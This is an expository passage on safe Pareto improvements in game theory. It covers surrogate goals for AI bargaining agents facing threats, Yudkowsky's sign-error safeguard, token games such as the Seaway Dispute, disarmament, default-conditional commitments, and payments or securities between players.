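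An advantage of $2 is a weak incentive, and small errors can remove it. The rival does better with the ads if the agent gives in less than about 59 percent of the time because it takes into account that burning money does the owner no harm. The rival also does better with the ads if it thinks there is more than about a 2 percent chance that the goal is a sham and the agent will ignore the threat. DiGiovanni suggests that a higher α can compensate threateners for this risk. If the rival puts the chance of a sham at 10 percent, α has to be about 1.3, so that burning $81 is as effective as $105 of ads.

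Oesterheld and colleagues mention another solution, which is to keep α at 1 but make the agent less willing to give in to original threats. Suppose it gives in to the threat of ads 58 percent of the time instead of 60. The rival then expects about $2 from threatening $105 of ads and $6 from threatening to burn the same amount. A rival who switches to the second threat does exactly as well as before. But a rival who has never heard of the surrogate goal will keep threatening to run ads and will have to carry out the threat more often, which raises the business's average loss from $168 to about $172.

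### Why it is only approximately an SPI

DiGiovanni calls this an approximate SPI because the argument assumes that nothing else changes. The threatener must make the same demands as often as before and be just as likely to carry out a threat, and the target must be just as likely to give in.

If the surrogate threat is cheaper for the rival than the original one, the rival may make threats it otherwise wouldn't, which can leave the business worse off. Threatening to run the ads is worthwhile only if the rival would gain more than $70 when the agent gives in, since 0.6 × 70 = 0.4 × 105. The threshold for threatening to burn $100 is about $67. A rival who would gain $68 would therefore make no threat by default, but now threatens to burn the money. If giving in also costs the business $68, it loses about $41 on average instead of nothing.

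Few rivals fall in this range if α is close to 1, but the range widens if the owner raises α to overcome rivals' doubts about the goal. With α at 1.3, a rival who fully believes in the goal would make the threat for any gain above about $54. DiGiovanni notes that a threatener who would have made the threat anyway might also demand very slightly more.

The owner's behaviour must also stay the same. An owner who no longer fears negative ads might tell the agent to refuse more often, or might antagonise rivals more freely. This may depend on whether the owner adopted the surrogate goal before or after deciding how hard to bargain.

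### Choosing the goal

Baumann calls a surrogate goal threatener-neutral if it leaves threats against the party exactly as attractive as before, threatener-friendly if it makes them more attractive, and threatener-hostile if it makes them less attractive. An α above 1 is slightly threatener-friendly, which is undesirable, as the example of the rival who would gain $68 shows.

Threateners who would lose from a threatener-hostile goal have a reason to punish parties for adopting it, so the goal may be less good for the target than it seems. To deter a party that is still considering the change, they would have to harm what it already cares about, which is its original goal. Baumann doesn't think this settles the matter, and says some hostile measures, such as a firm commitment not to give in, may turn out to be valuable. A party that wants to use them might adopt a neutral surrogate goal first,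 so that any punishment falls on the surrogate.

Neutrality is hard to maintain because the difficulty of carrying out each threat varies. Baumann's example of a surrogate goal is to prevent the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. Such a sphere would weigh almost 900 kilograms, so only a very rich threatener could make one, whereas many people could carry out a death threat. Better mining could make platinum cheaper, or demand from other industries could make it scarce. Making the sphere is also legal, unlike killing someone. Baumann recommends a surrogate that becomes easier or harder to threaten along with the original goal, or a rule that picks a suitable surrogate for each situation. Burning money works fairly well as a surrogate threat, because the threatener can burn whatever amount the original threat would have cost.

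Threateners should also have no reason to threaten the original goal and the surrogate goal together. If a person who fears being killed adopts the goal of preventing murder, a single death threat targets both. Even if the goals are unrelated, a threatener who wants to make the largest possible threat might threaten to kill the person and build the sphere. Baumann therefore suggests an open-ended surrogate goal. If the agent minds larger spheres more, a threatener who wants to raise the stakes can threaten to build a larger one instead of adding a death threat.

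The extra goal can also distract the agent from its ordinary work. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of an agent that wastes resources campaigning against art installations in which people burn banknotes. The platinum sphere avoids this problem because such spheres hardly ever occur. Another solution is to make the goal dormant, so that the agent minds the event only if someone causes it to carry out a threat. The agent must then tell threats from ordinary trade, which Baumann thinks is quite difficult. For example, a supplier who refuses to deliver without a higher price could be making a threat or setting a price.

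A more ambitious version uses an outcome that the owner would welcome. The agent might dread the rival giving $100 to the owner's favourite charity, so that carrying out a threat does some good. Baumann considers this variant particularly brittle. Without a dormant goal, the agent would have a reason to prevent other people's donations too. The rival might also like the charity and so lose less by carrying out the threat, which would encourage more threats.

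A threat is harder to replace if carrying it out has useful side effects for the threatener. *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* (Baumann, 2018) compares a punch in the face with a light tap on the chest. Even if the victim sincerely minds the tap more, only the punch might knock the victim out and end the fight. Similarly, negative ads might send customers to the rival, but burning money would not. If the rival values those customers, the ads' net cost to the rival is lower than their price, so the surrogate threat has to be cheaper to compete. The owner may not know how much cheaper. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models this problem.

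### Getting threateners to believe in it

A threatener acts on what it believes the agent cares about, so a rival that hasn't heard of the surrogate goal, or doesn't believe the agent has it, will threaten to run ads as before. Baumann regards this as a fairly harmless failure, since the agent still cares about its original goal and responds as it would have without the surrogate. An agent that only pretends to have the surrogate goal could ignore threats against it, but a rival that sees through the pretence will go back to threatening to run ads.

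An agent that really has the surrogate goal may want to hide it, because nobody would threaten to burn money if they didn't know the agent minded. Baumann therefore thinks it is easier to announce the goal before adopting it. Developers could also give an AI the surrogate goal from the start.

Observers often judge what an agent values by what it does. If it goes to great lengths to avoid death, it probably wants to survive. But an ideal surrogate goal has almost no effect on what the agent does from day to day, so they have little evidence that the goal is real. Baumann points out that an agent could prove its sincerity by spending resources on the goal, but a good surrogate goal is supposed to avoid that waste. The better solution would be to build AI systems whose goals anyone can inspect. Threateners might also be able to simulate the agent accurately to see how it responds.

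Even an agent that sincerely holds a surrogate goal may fail to redirect threats if threateners rely on what they know about agents in general. An attacker expects a punch in the face to work because everyone dislikes being punched, and has no reason to make an exception for a person who claims to dread a tap on the chest. To change that expectation, a large part of the population would have to adopt the same surrogate goal and act on it, which is hard to coordinate. Baumann suggests this may partly explain why we rarely see surrogate goals among people.

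### Keeping the agent from changing it again

Once the agent cares about preventing money from being burned, it has the same reason to protect itself from threats that its owner had. It could adopt a second surrogate goal to draw threats away from the first, or delete the first so that nobody has a reason to threaten to burn money.

An agent that minds both outcomes about equally isn't very tempted to delete its surrogate goal, because threateners would go back to the ads. Adding a second surrogate goal would help the agent, and it need not hurt the owner if the new target is also worthless to the owner. But each change must again be credible and threatener-neutral, and a rival who expects further changes has little reason to rely on the current goal.

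To make the commitment that Baumann proposes as a remedy, the agent could adopt a further goal of keeping its current goals. A simple ban on changing goals might be too crude, because there could be good reasons to change them that nobody has thought of yet.

### Yudkowsky's version

The objection that agents would rewrite their goals comes from *Separation from hyperexistential risk* (Yudkowsky, 2017). There, the added goal has a broader purpose, which is to keep an AI's design far from outcomes worse than extinction. A threat could lead to such an outcome, but so could an accident. For example, a sign error could make an AI that maximises V, an exact statement of human values, maximise −V instead.

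As a patch, Yudkowsky considers giving the AI the goal U = V + W. Under W, the worst possible event is someone writing a certain meaningless string of characters on a piece of paper. If the sign of U then flips, the AI fills the universe with such pieces of paper. This would still kill everyone, but nothing worse would happen.

W doesn't need to be credible or threatener-neutral to protect against accidents, because that protection doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs about the AI. But W must outweigh everything in V, because an AI that minimises U will put its resources into whatever lowers U most. By contrast, the owner's agent should mind burning money only about as much as the ads.

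The greater weight gives the AI a stronger reason to leave W out when it designs a successor. The AI considers the paper worse than anything humans fear, and almost nothing could cause the paper to exist in large amounts except an error or a threat involving W itself. However, a sign error in a successor without W could be far worse for humans.

Yudkowsky suggests that W could instead concern an event that would probably happen at least once anyway, so that deleting W would not be enough to prevent it. The designers would then have to weight W so that the AI makes only a small effort to prevent the event and doesn't neglect V.

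Yudkowsky prefers to give early AI systems limited tasks, without a full description of human values and especially without a description of the things people dislike more than death. A sign error then can't direct the AI towards those things, because nothing in its design identifies them. This approach would rule out an early AI that tries to learn human values in general. Baumann's surrogate goal instead leaves the original values in place and offers threateners a less harmful target.

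### Changing the response without changing the values

An agent can respond to threats to burn money as if it cared about them, without caring about them. DiGiovanni uses "surrogate goal" to mean a change to the agent's preferences, so that it dislikes the surrogate outcome for its own sake. Concession equivalence concerns only how the agent bargains. An agent could achieve it by working out how it would respond to the corresponding threat to run ads and then responding the same way, as in one of the methods that Oesterheld and colleagues tried with language models.

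This approach avoids several of the earlier problems, because an agent that doesn't mind burning money has no reason to campaign against it or to look for a second surrogate goal. But when the rival makes the threat, the agent knows that refusing would do the business no harm, so it needs a binding commitment to give in anyway at the usual rate. If the agent's values have changed, giving in serves its own goals.

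Baumann notes that an agent that follows updateless decision theory could redirect threats without changing its values. It chooses the best overall policy for responding to whatever it might observe, then follows that policy even when another action would be better in the case at hand. If the best policy is to take surrogate threats seriously, the agent does so.

Changing the agent's values might also make it easier to convince others than changing only its policy. DiGiovanni suggests that if an AI has a surrogate goal and full control of the bargaining, others might only need to verify the change to its goals. If only the policy has changed, the rival has to verify that the agent responds to a threat to burn money as it would have responded if the rival had threatened to run ads instead.

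## What can parties do when nobody can verify an agent's goals?

In the SPI for the Demand Game, an outsider can check the ban on militaries by looking for soldiers. The false payoff for a clash is much harder to check, because it only affects how the delegates decide. Suppose Alice demands the desert. She may have ignored the false payoff, or she may have taken it seriously and judged that Bob would probably refrain. Her demand looks the same either way, so Bobbesia can't tell whether Aliceland has cheated.

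Sauerberg and Oesterheld avoid this problem by using only commitments that are *ex post verifiable*, meaning that the other parties or an outside observer can tell from how the game was played whether a party kept its promise. They think almost any outside enforcement depends on this, since nobody can punish a breach they can't detect. Such commitments also let the parties play the changed game themselves, with the goals they already have, so they don't need delegates.

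When nobody can verify an agent's goals, parties can promise not to use certain actions (disarmament), to base their actions on the result of a substitute game (a token game), or to base them on what the parties would otherwise have done (a default-conditional commitment).

### Disarmament

In this literature, a party disarms when it commits not to take certain actions, whether or not they involve weapons. It can disarm alone or as part of a joint agreement.

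Disarmament helps when one side's giving up an action changes what the other side has reason to do. In the Temptation Game, for example, Player 2 can leave access free once Player 1 gives up stealing. Under the dominance assumption, giving up an action that is already strictly dominated has no effect.

Disarmament can also improve a game without removing the need to bargain. Sauerberg and Oesterheld give the example of Alice and Bob negotiating a contract. In the smaller version below, each makes a Low or a High demand, and Alice's payoff is listed first.

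| | Bob: Low | Bob: High |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice: Low** | 3, 3 | 2, 5 |
| **Alice: High** | 5, 2 | 0, 0 |

Alice is a contract lawyer and can put loopholes in the fine print. Bob can insist on a simple contract, which leaves little room for loopholes but is less flexible. Whatever the demands, these choices add the following amounts to the payoffs:

| | Simple contract | Flexible contract |
|---|---|---|
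| **Loopholes** | 0, 0 | +2, −1 |
| **No loopholes** | −1, 0 | +1, +1 |

Alice gains 1 from loopholes under either kind of contract, so by default she includes them. Bob expects this and insists on a simple contract. The two then play the demand game with its original payoffs.

If Alice credibly gives up loopholes, Bob does better with a flexible contract, and both get 1 more for every combination of demands. The new demand game is isomorphic to the old one, so they should make the same demands as before. They may still both demand High, but each then gets 1 instead of 0. (Sauerberg and Oesterheld's own version has three levels of demand. With the payoffs they print, Bob is indifferent between the two contracts after Alice's promise, so strict dominance doesn't imply that he would switch. The amounts above give him a reason to.)

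Alice could make her promise more credible by giving it in front of the couple's mutual friends. In the smaller version, breaking it would gain her 1, so their disapproval has to lower her payoff by more than 1. The friends also have to find out that she broke it, and a well-hidden loophole might go unnoticed for years.

Many games have no disarmament SPI. In the Demand Game, for example, banning militaries doesn't work without the false payoff for a clash.

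### Token games and the Seaway Dispute

In a token game, the parties announce moves after committing to translate the outcome into real actions. The announcements affect payoffs only through those actions, so no party has to pretend to have goals it doesn't have.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld illustrate this with the two countries that dispute a newly opened sea passage. Each country's established territory includes some of the passage, but most of it was unclaimed ice. Each country claims either the Full seaway or only the disputed Part, either with its Navy or by Announcement, so the four actions are PN, PA, FN and FA. Country 1 picks the row and gets the first payoff.

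| | PN | PA | FN | FA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **PN** | −10, −10 | 5, 0 | 10, −10 | 10, −10 |
| **PA** | 0, 5 | 2, 2 | 10, −10 | 10, −10 |
| **FN** | −10, 10 | −10, 10 | −50, −50 | 8, −1 |
| **FA** | −10, 10 | −10, 10 | −1, 8 | 2, 2 |

If only one country claims the other's territory, international outrage leaves the claimant with −10 and the other country with 10. PA therefore strictly dominates both FA and FN. For Country 1, PA gives 0, 2, 10 and 10 against the four actions of Country 2, while FN gives −10, −10, −50 and 8, and FA gives −10, −10, −1 and 2. The same is true for Country 2.

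Removing FA and FN leaves the top left quarter of the table, which is a game of Chicken. A navy beats an announcement, two announcements lead to joint control, and two navies lead to war. If both countries expect to get 5, they can't agree on a fixed outcome, but they can agree to settle the dispute with this token game:

| | Token PN | Token PA |
|---|---|---|
| **Token PN** | −4, −4 | 5, 2 |
| **Token PA** | 2, 5 | 3.2, 3.2 |

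Each payoff v in the reduced game has become 0.6v + 2. This turns 2 into 3.2, 0 into 2 and −10 into −4, and leaves 5 unchanged. The two games are therefore isomorphic, and no payoff has fallen. (In their 2025 preprint, Sauerberg and Oesterheld print −5.5 for the clash, which doesn't fit the formula. The version published at the AAAI conference in 2026 has −4.)

The countries must produce these payoffs with real actions. They do so by committing to a lottery for each token outcome:

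| Token outcome | What the countries then do | Average payoffs | Default payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PA, PA | (PA, PA) 20%, (FN, FA) 40%, (FA, FN) 40% | 3.2, 3.2 | 2, 2 |
| PN, PA | (FN, FA) 2/3, (FA, FN) 1/3 | 5, 2 | 5, 0 |
| PA, PN | (FN, FA) 1/3, (FA, FN) 2/3 | 2, 5 | 0, 5 |
| PN, PN | (PA, PA) 1/2, (PN, PN) 1/2 | −4, −4 | −10, −10 |

In the second row, for example, Country 1 expects ⅔ × 8 + ⅓ × (−1) = 5, and Country 2 expects ⅔ × (−1) + ⅓ × 8 = 2. A country that would have sent its navy to the disputed part should announce Token PN, and one that would have made a diplomatic claim should announce Token PA. Neither country's average payoff falls, whatever the default.

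The gain is possible because controlling the whole seaway is worth more than controlling part of it. When one country claims all of it with its navy and the other only announces a claim, the payoffs total 7, compared with at most 5 in the reduced game. The countries can't reach this outcome without a commitment, because the country that gets −1 could get 10 by claiming only the disputed part.

The proof still relies on the isomorphism assumption. The token payoffs are real, so the players have no reason to discount them the way Alice might discount the false payoffs in her contract. But a government that is reluctant to send warships may find it easy to write "PN" on paper. The countries might then clash more often in the token game than they would have at sea.

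### What "safe" means when there is a lottery

Sauerberg and Oesterheld distinguish two types of token game. In a pure token game, each token outcome leads to a single outcome of the original game, so the parties get exactly the payoffs in the token table. In a correlated token game, a token outcome can lead to a lottery over joint actions, so the parties get those payoffs only on average. The Seaway Dispute needs a correlated token game because no single outcome improves on the payoffs (5, 0) or (0, 5), so a pure token game would have to leave both unchanged. A rescaling that leaves two of a player's payoffs unchanged leaves all of them unchanged, so nothing would improve.

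A country can therefore take part in an SPI and end up worse off than it would have been by default. Suppose Country 1 would have won the disputed part, for a payoff of 5. After the token game, it has a one in three chance of getting −1. For every token outcome, the SPI guarantees only that the country's average payoff over the draw is at least as high as its default payoff.

In game theory, this is usually enough, because payoffs are scaled so that a party always prefers the gamble with the higher average payoff. Any dislike of risk is already included in the payoffs, but they have to be accurate. If a government would fall after losing part of its own waters, its payoff for that outcome may be far below −1, and the lottery may then be worse for it than the default.

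### Keeping the moves simultaneous and the draw honest

The countries have to choose their tokens without seeing each other's choices. If Country 2 sees that Country 1 has announced Token PN, its best reply is Token PA. Country 1 could then get its favourite outcome by announcing first, even if the countries would have moved simultaneously in the original dispute.

One solution is for both countries to write their moves on paper and turn the papers over together. Countries that are far apart can use a cryptographic commitment, the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope. Each country scrambles its move together with a long random number and publishes the result. The random number prevents the other country from finding the move by trying both possibilities. Once both have published, they reveal their moves and random numbers, and each checks that the other's match the result the other published.

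A public coin toss can settle the lottery, or the countries can generate the randomness themselves. Each submits a string of random bits, again in a sealed envelope, so that neither can see the other's string before choosing its own. They then open the envelopes and compare the strings position by position, writing 0 where the bits agree and 1 where they differ. The result is random if at least one country chose its bits at random. The country that opens its envelope second can work out the result beforehand and refuse to open it, so the agreement should treat a refusal as a breach.

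The draw is public, so everyone knows which actions the countries are supposed to take. Some other schemes for coordinating actions give each player a private signal, but Sauerberg and Oesterheld note that this would generally make it impossible to check afterwards who had followed instructions.

### Promises based on the default

In a default-conditional commitment, the parties promise in advance which outcome, or lottery over outcomes, will replace each possible default. The commitment takes effect after they have credibly revealed their default, meaning what they would have done without the commitment.

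Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that if every party can do this, an SPI exists if and only if the reduced game contains an inefficient outcome. The parties replace that outcome with one that is better for some and worse for none, and leave the other outcomes unchanged. If every outcome in the reduced game is efficient, any change would hurt someone. The dominance assumption determines which outcomes can occur by default. The isomorphism assumption is not needed, because the default outcome and the rule together determine the result.

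In Symmetric Chicken, the only inefficient outcome is the crash. The drivers could promise that if both would have Dared, both will Swerve. Each then gets 3 instead of −9, and the other three outcomes stay the same. A token game can't achieve this because it would have to leave the efficient payoffs of (5, 1) and (1, 5) unchanged, which would fix the scale for both players and keep the crash at −9. The Demand Game has no token SPI for the same reason.

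The drivers must settle their plans independently of the promise. Under the new rule, a driver who Dares gets 3 if the other Dares and 5 if the other Swerves, while a driver who Swerves gets 1 and 3 in those cases, so a driver who can still change plans has a reason to Dare.

A party can also make such a promise alone. Sauerberg and Oesterheld use a more complicated Temptation Game, in which Player 1 can steal in two ways (T1 and T2) or refrain in two ways (R1 and R2). Player 2 can control access in two ways (C1 and C2) or leave it free in two ways (F1 and F2).

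| | F1 | F2 | C1 | C2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **T1** | 6, 0 | 6, 0 | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **T2** | 6, 0 | 6, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 4 |
| **R1** | 5, 3 | 3, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **R2** | 2, 2 | 3, 5 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

By default, Player 1 steals and Player 2 controls access, so the outcome falls in the top right quarter of the table. Suppose Player 1 promises to play R1 if she would have played T1, and R2 if she would have played T2. Player 2 then does better by leaving access free. His payoffs are exactly 1 higher than in the corresponding default outcomes, so he has the same reasons as before to choose version 1 or version 2. Player 1's payoffs rise from 4, 1, 1 and 2 to 5, 3, 2 and 3.

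Tying Player 1's new action to her old one keeps Player 2 from ending up worse off. If she only gave up stealing and then chose freely between R1 and R2, she might choose R1 even if she would have played T2 by default, because R1 is never worse for her than R2 and sometimes better. Player 2 could then get 3 at (R1, F1) instead of the 4 he would have got at (T2, C2).

Sauerberg and Oesterheld call it a strong assumption that a party can prove what it would have done by default, but suggest that it sometimes holds. If everyone knows that a player planned to copy a public figure, or to follow the recommendation of a forthcoming paper, they can see the player's default once the figure acts or the paper comes out. Plans that exist only in someone's head are harder to prove, because a driver who says "I would have Dared" may just be trying to look tough.

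Finding out what the parties would have done by default is easier when their strategies are computer programs. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé's *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes programs that work out what the default programs would do against each other and, if the result is inefficient, replace it with a Pareto improvement. A trusted third party could also compare the default outcome with the alternatives. In *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021), players submit their actions to a mediator and say whether it may act for them. If at least two agree, it looks for the outcome with the highest total payoff for those who agreed, provided that each of them gets at least what the submitted actions would have yielded. The submitted actions may not be the players' true defaults, though, because the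 players choose them knowing what the mediator will do.

### What someone has to enforce

| Method | What others must be able to check | Possible enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Altered goals | How the agent makes decisions | Inspection of the agent |
| Disarmament | Whether a party used a forbidden action | Courts, contracts or reputation |
| Token game | The announced moves, the draw and the actions taken | Courts, contracts or reputation |
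| Default-conditional commitment | What the parties would have done, and the actions taken | Inspection or a public source for the default, plus courts, contracts or reputation |

Default-conditional commitments bring back part of the verification problem, since other parties may have to look inside an agent to learn its default. But those parties only need to know what the agent would do in one particular game, which may be easier to establish than its goals.

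Parties need a way to prevent breaches as well as see them. Two companies can rely on a court to enforce a contract, but two countries may have only their reputations at stake. Suppose that in the Seaway Dispute, the draw tells Country 1 to announce a claim to the full seaway while Country 2 claims it by navy. Country 1 gets −1 if it obeys and 10 if it claims only the disputed part. To deter it from disobeying, the damage to its reputation has to exceed 11, more than twice what it would get by winning the disputed part in the default game.

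Enforcement is hardest when the token game ends in a clash and the coin then selects war. Both countries would then rather not fight, and neither would object if the other backed out. They could agree to make two announcements instead, which would give each 2. But if they expect this from the start, a token clash is worth 2 rather than −4. Token PN then yields 2 against Token PN and 5 against Token PA, while Token PA yields 2 and 3.2 against the same announcements. A country should therefore announce Token PN unless it is certain that the other will do the same. If both announce it, each gets 2, so a country that would have got 5 by default loses 3.

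The countries can't avoid this by choosing a different lottery. The payoffs after a clash must average −4 for each country, or −8 in total, and the only outcomes of the original game with a negative total are the two naval wars. The threat of a real war therefore has to remain credible even when both sides want to withdraw it. In their later paper, Sauerberg and Oesterheld also let the parties commit to destroy something of value. Here, both countries could announce claims to the disputed part, which gives each a payoff of 2, and then each forfeit a deposit worth 6, which brings the payoff down to −4. Both would still want their deposits back, but a third party that already holds the money can destroy it far more easily than it can make two unwilling countries fight.

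## Which games allow a safe Pareto improvement, and do payments help?

The Seaway Dispute has an SPI based on a token game, but Symmetric Chicken and the Demand Game do not. The difference comes from how an isomorphism SPI can change a player's payoffs.

### Why some payoffs cannot move

An isomorphism SPI changes each payoff v of player i to mᵢv + bᵢ, where mᵢ is positive and both mᵢ and bᵢ are the same for every outcome. The parties therefore can't improve one outcome and leave the rest alone. The change is safe only if mᵢv + bᵢ is at least v for every payoff v that player i can get in the reduced game.

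Suppose one of a player's payoffs, f, has to stay the same. Then mf + b = f, and the player's gain at any other payoff v is

mv + b − v = (m − 1)(v − f).

If m is below 1, payoffs below f rise and payoffs above f fall. If m is above 1, the reverse happens. So if f is the player's highest payoff, the parties can raise the others with an m below 1, and if f is the lowest, they can raise the others with an m above 1. If f lies in between, any m other than 1 makes some outcome worse, so none of the player's payoffs can change. Nor can any of them change if two different payoffs have to stay the same, as we saw with pure token games.

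A safe Pareto improvement has to leave a pair of payoffs unchanged if the pair is efficient, since raising one player's payoff would lower the other's. Efficiency is judged against every lottery over outcomes of the original game, including outcomes the players would never reach on their own. In the Seaway Dispute, (5, 0) is efficient within the reduced game, but the countries can raise it to (5, 2) with a lottery over claims to the full seaway.

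If the reduced game of two players contains two different efficient pairs, no token SPI exists. The pairs must differ for both players, because if one player got the same in both, the pair that gave the other player more would be a Pareto improvement. Each player therefore has two different payoffs that must stay the same. In Symmetric Chicken, (5, 1) and (1, 5) are both efficient, so each player's m and b must satisfy 5m + b = 5 and m + b = 1. The only solution is m = 1 and b = 0, which leaves the crash at −9.

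This argument doesn't work for three players. If (4, 0, 2) and (0, 4, 2) are both efficient, they fix two payoffs for each of the first two players but only one for the third, so the third player's other payoffs might still rise.

In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld work out the remaining two-player cases. If the reduced game contains no efficient pair, a token SPI always exists, because the parties can move every payoff a small fraction of the way towards the best that player could get. If it contains exactly one, an SPI exists when that pair is at the end of both players' ranges of payoffs, and none exists when it is in the middle of both. If the pair is at the end of only one player's range, an SPI exists only if that player's other payoffs can rise while the other player's stay the same.

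Two players therefore need dominated actions to gain much from a plain token game. If dominance removes nothing, every efficient outcome remains in the reduced game. Then either there are at least two different efficient pairs, which rules out an SPI, or a single outcome is best for both players, and they could simply agree on it.

### Burning something of value

Chicken with Concede is a useful test of whether the parties can do better with stronger commitments. This variant of Chicken, which the first section's altered game is based on, gives Player 2 a third action, Concede.

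| | Player 2 Dares | Player 2 Swerves | Player 2 Concedes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 Dares** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| **Player 1 Swerves** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

Swerve strictly dominates Concede for Player 2, so the reduced game is Symmetric Chicken. But the players can now use lotteries that include (8, 0). A lottery with a 4/7 chance of (8, 0) and a 3/7 chance of (1, 5) gives Player 1 an average of 5 and Player 2 about 2.14, which improves on (5, 1). A similar lottery gives them averages of 3 and about 3.57, which improves on (3, 3). So (1, 5) is the only efficient pair in the reduced game.

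Player 1's payoff of 1 is in the middle of her range, so none of her payoffs can change. Player 2's payoff of 5 is his highest, so his other payoffs could rise towards it. But a plain token game would have to raise Player 2's payoff for a crash above −9 while keeping Player 1's at exactly −9. Only the crash gives Player 1 as little as −9, and any lottery that includes another outcome gives her more, so no plain token SPI exists.

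The players can get around this if they can commit to burn utility, which means to destroy something they value, such as money. After a token clash, both swerve, which gives each of them 3. Player 1 then burns 12 and Player 2 burns 8. The payoffs are −9 and −5. Player 2's payoffs all follow the formula (5v + 10)/7, and Player 1's stay as they were:

| Default payoffs | Payoffs with burning |
|---|---|
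| −9, −9 | −9, −5 |
| 5, 1 | 5, 2.14 |
| 1, 5 | 1, 5 |
| 3, 3 | 3, 3.57 |

Player 1 destroys 12 after swerving safely because she would otherwise have more reason to Dare, as with the padded cars.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld use a larger game to show that burning can make an SPI possible, and they prove exactly when it does for two players. An SPI with burning exists if the reduced game has no efficient pair. One also exists if there is exactly one efficient pair, that pair gives some player their highest payoff in the reduced game, and that player has at least one other payoff there. Two efficient pairs rule out an SPI even with burning, so burning doesn't make one possible in Symmetric Chicken.

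They also show that when a two-player game has no plain token SPI, burning can benefit only one of the players. In the example, this is because the efficient pair lay in the middle of Player 1's range, which made burning necessary but also prevents any of her payoffs from changing.

### Payments between the players

If the players can pay each other, only the total payoff of an outcome matters, because they can redivide it afterwards. They can produce any pair of payoffs whose total lies between the lowest and the highest total in the original game. An outcome that is efficient without payments can therefore be replaced by one that is better for both players, unless it already has the highest total.

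In Chicken with Concede, the highest total is 8, and no outcome in the reduced game has a total above 6. Both players can gain. The altered game turns each payoff v into 0.5v + 2.5, and the players can produce it as follows:

| Token outcome | What the players then do | Payment | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Dare | Crash with probability 5/12, otherwise both swerve | None | −2, −2 |
| Only Player 1 Dares | Player 1 dares, Player 2 concedes | Player 1 pays 3 | 5, 3 |
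| Only Player 2 Dares | Player 1 dares, Player 2 concedes | Player 1 pays 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both Swerve | Player 1 dares, Player 2 concedes | Player 1 pays 4 | 4, 4 |

Another SPI would add 1 to every payoff, turning (5, 1) into (6, 2) and the crash into (−8, −8). A player who expects to win would prefer this SPI, while one who fears a crash would prefer the first. If Concede were worth at least 10 in total, the players could avoid the problem by agreeing to give each of them 5 for certain, since neither can get more than 5 in the reduced game.

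For any number of players, Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that an SPI with payments exists in two cases. In one, no outcome in the reduced game has the highest total found in the original game. In the other, some outcomes do, but there is a player who

- gets the same payoff in all of them,
- has no higher payoff, or no lower one, in the reduced game, and
- has at least one other payoff there.

Symmetric Chicken fails both tests. Three of its outcomes, with payoffs (5, 1), (3, 3) and (1, 5), have the highest total, 6. No payments between the players can make one player better off in any of these outcomes without making the other worse off.

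A small asymmetry changes this. In Asymmetric Chicken, Player 1 gets 6 instead of 5 for daring when Player 2 swerves. That outcome now has the highest total in the game, 7, and is the only one that must stay the same. Player 2's payoff of 1 there is in the middle of his range, so none of his payoffs can change. Player 1's payoff of 6 is her highest, so her other payoffs can rise towards it. The outcome (1, 5) limits how far they can rise. Its total can't exceed 7 and Player 2 must keep 5, so Player 1's payoff there can rise from 1 to at most 2, a fifth of the way to 6. Applying the same fraction to all her payoffs changes each payoff v to 0.8v + 1.2.

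| Outcome | Original payoffs | Payoffs with the SPI |
|---|---|---|
| Both Dare | −9, −9 | −6, −9 |
| Only Player 1 Dares | 6, 1 | 6, 1 |
| Only Player 2 Dares | 1, 5 | 2, 5 |
| Both Swerve | 3, 3 | 3.6, 3 |

For example, if only Player 2 Dares in the token game, the players carry out (Dare, Swerve) for payoffs of 6 and 1, and Player 1 pays 4. This SPI works even though the original game has no dominated actions.

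Player 2 gets nothing out of it. Player 1 might offer a fixed fee for his cooperation, but then the arrangement would no longer be safe for her, because if she would have won by default, she would get 6 minus the fee. She might still think the fee worth paying on average, but she would need probabilities to decide.

After a token clash, the players still have to produce payoffs of −6 and −9. One way is to crash with probability 0.88 and otherwise let Player 1 win, while Player 2 pays 1.2 to Player 1 in either case. So the SPI only reduces the chance of a real crash after a clash from 100 to 88 percent. The players could avoid crashing by burning value instead, but their payoffs would be the same.

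These results assume that players have unlimited budgets, that no utility is lost in a transfer, and that a payment is worth as much to the player who receives it as to the player who makes it. These conditions are hard to meet in Chicken, where a driver's payoff may be admiration from friends. In Chicken with Concede, if more than two sevenths of every payment is lost, Player 1 can no longer compensate Player 2 for giving up the outcome (1, 5), because he would receive less than 5 even if she transferred 7 of her 8. The outcome (1, 5) then becomes efficient again, and she can no longer gain from any SPI.

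### Selling a security to an outsider

In Symmetric Chicken, any extra value has to come from outside the game. Sauerberg and Oesterheld propose that the players sell a security, a contract that pays its holder under stated conditions. They call the buyer an outside bettor.

The players agree to swerve in every case, so they never crash. They settle the result of the token game with money. If only one player Dares in the token game, the other pays that player 2, which turns (3, 3) into (5, 1) or (1, 5). If both Dare, each pays 12 to the holder of the security, which leaves each player with −9. The security therefore pays 24 if both Dare and nothing otherwise. The players split the price they received for the security equally, whatever happens in the token game. Every payoff v becomes v plus half the price, so the incentives are the same as in the original game.

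If the bettor expects the random equilibrium, the chance of a clash is 1/36 and the security is worth 24/36 = 2/3. At that price, each player receives 1/3. If the bettor is right about how they play, each player's expected payoff rises from 8/3 to 3, and their total rises from 16/3 to 6, the most the game can yield.

More generally, if a bettor pays the full expected value of the security, then under that bettor's beliefs the players' expected total equals the highest total in the game. Competition could push the price that high, for instance in an auction among several bettors with the same beliefs. But the players gain from any positive price, and even a cautious bettor should offer something unless the bettor is certain that the security will never pay. If a bettor thinks that every outcome in the reduced game is possible and that no others are, an SPI exists unless all of those outcomes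 have the same total and no removed outcome has a higher one.

The arrangement isn't an SPI for the bettor, who is making an ordinary bet and needs probabilities to price it. Sauerberg and Oesterheld compare it to insurance in reverse, because the players receive a fixed sum at the start and pay out when things go badly. A token clash still costs each player 12, so they must be able to pay. But the security eases a problem from the naval war in the Seaway Dispute, where both countries would have wanted to cancel the punishment, because the bettor is owed 24 and has every reason to collect it.

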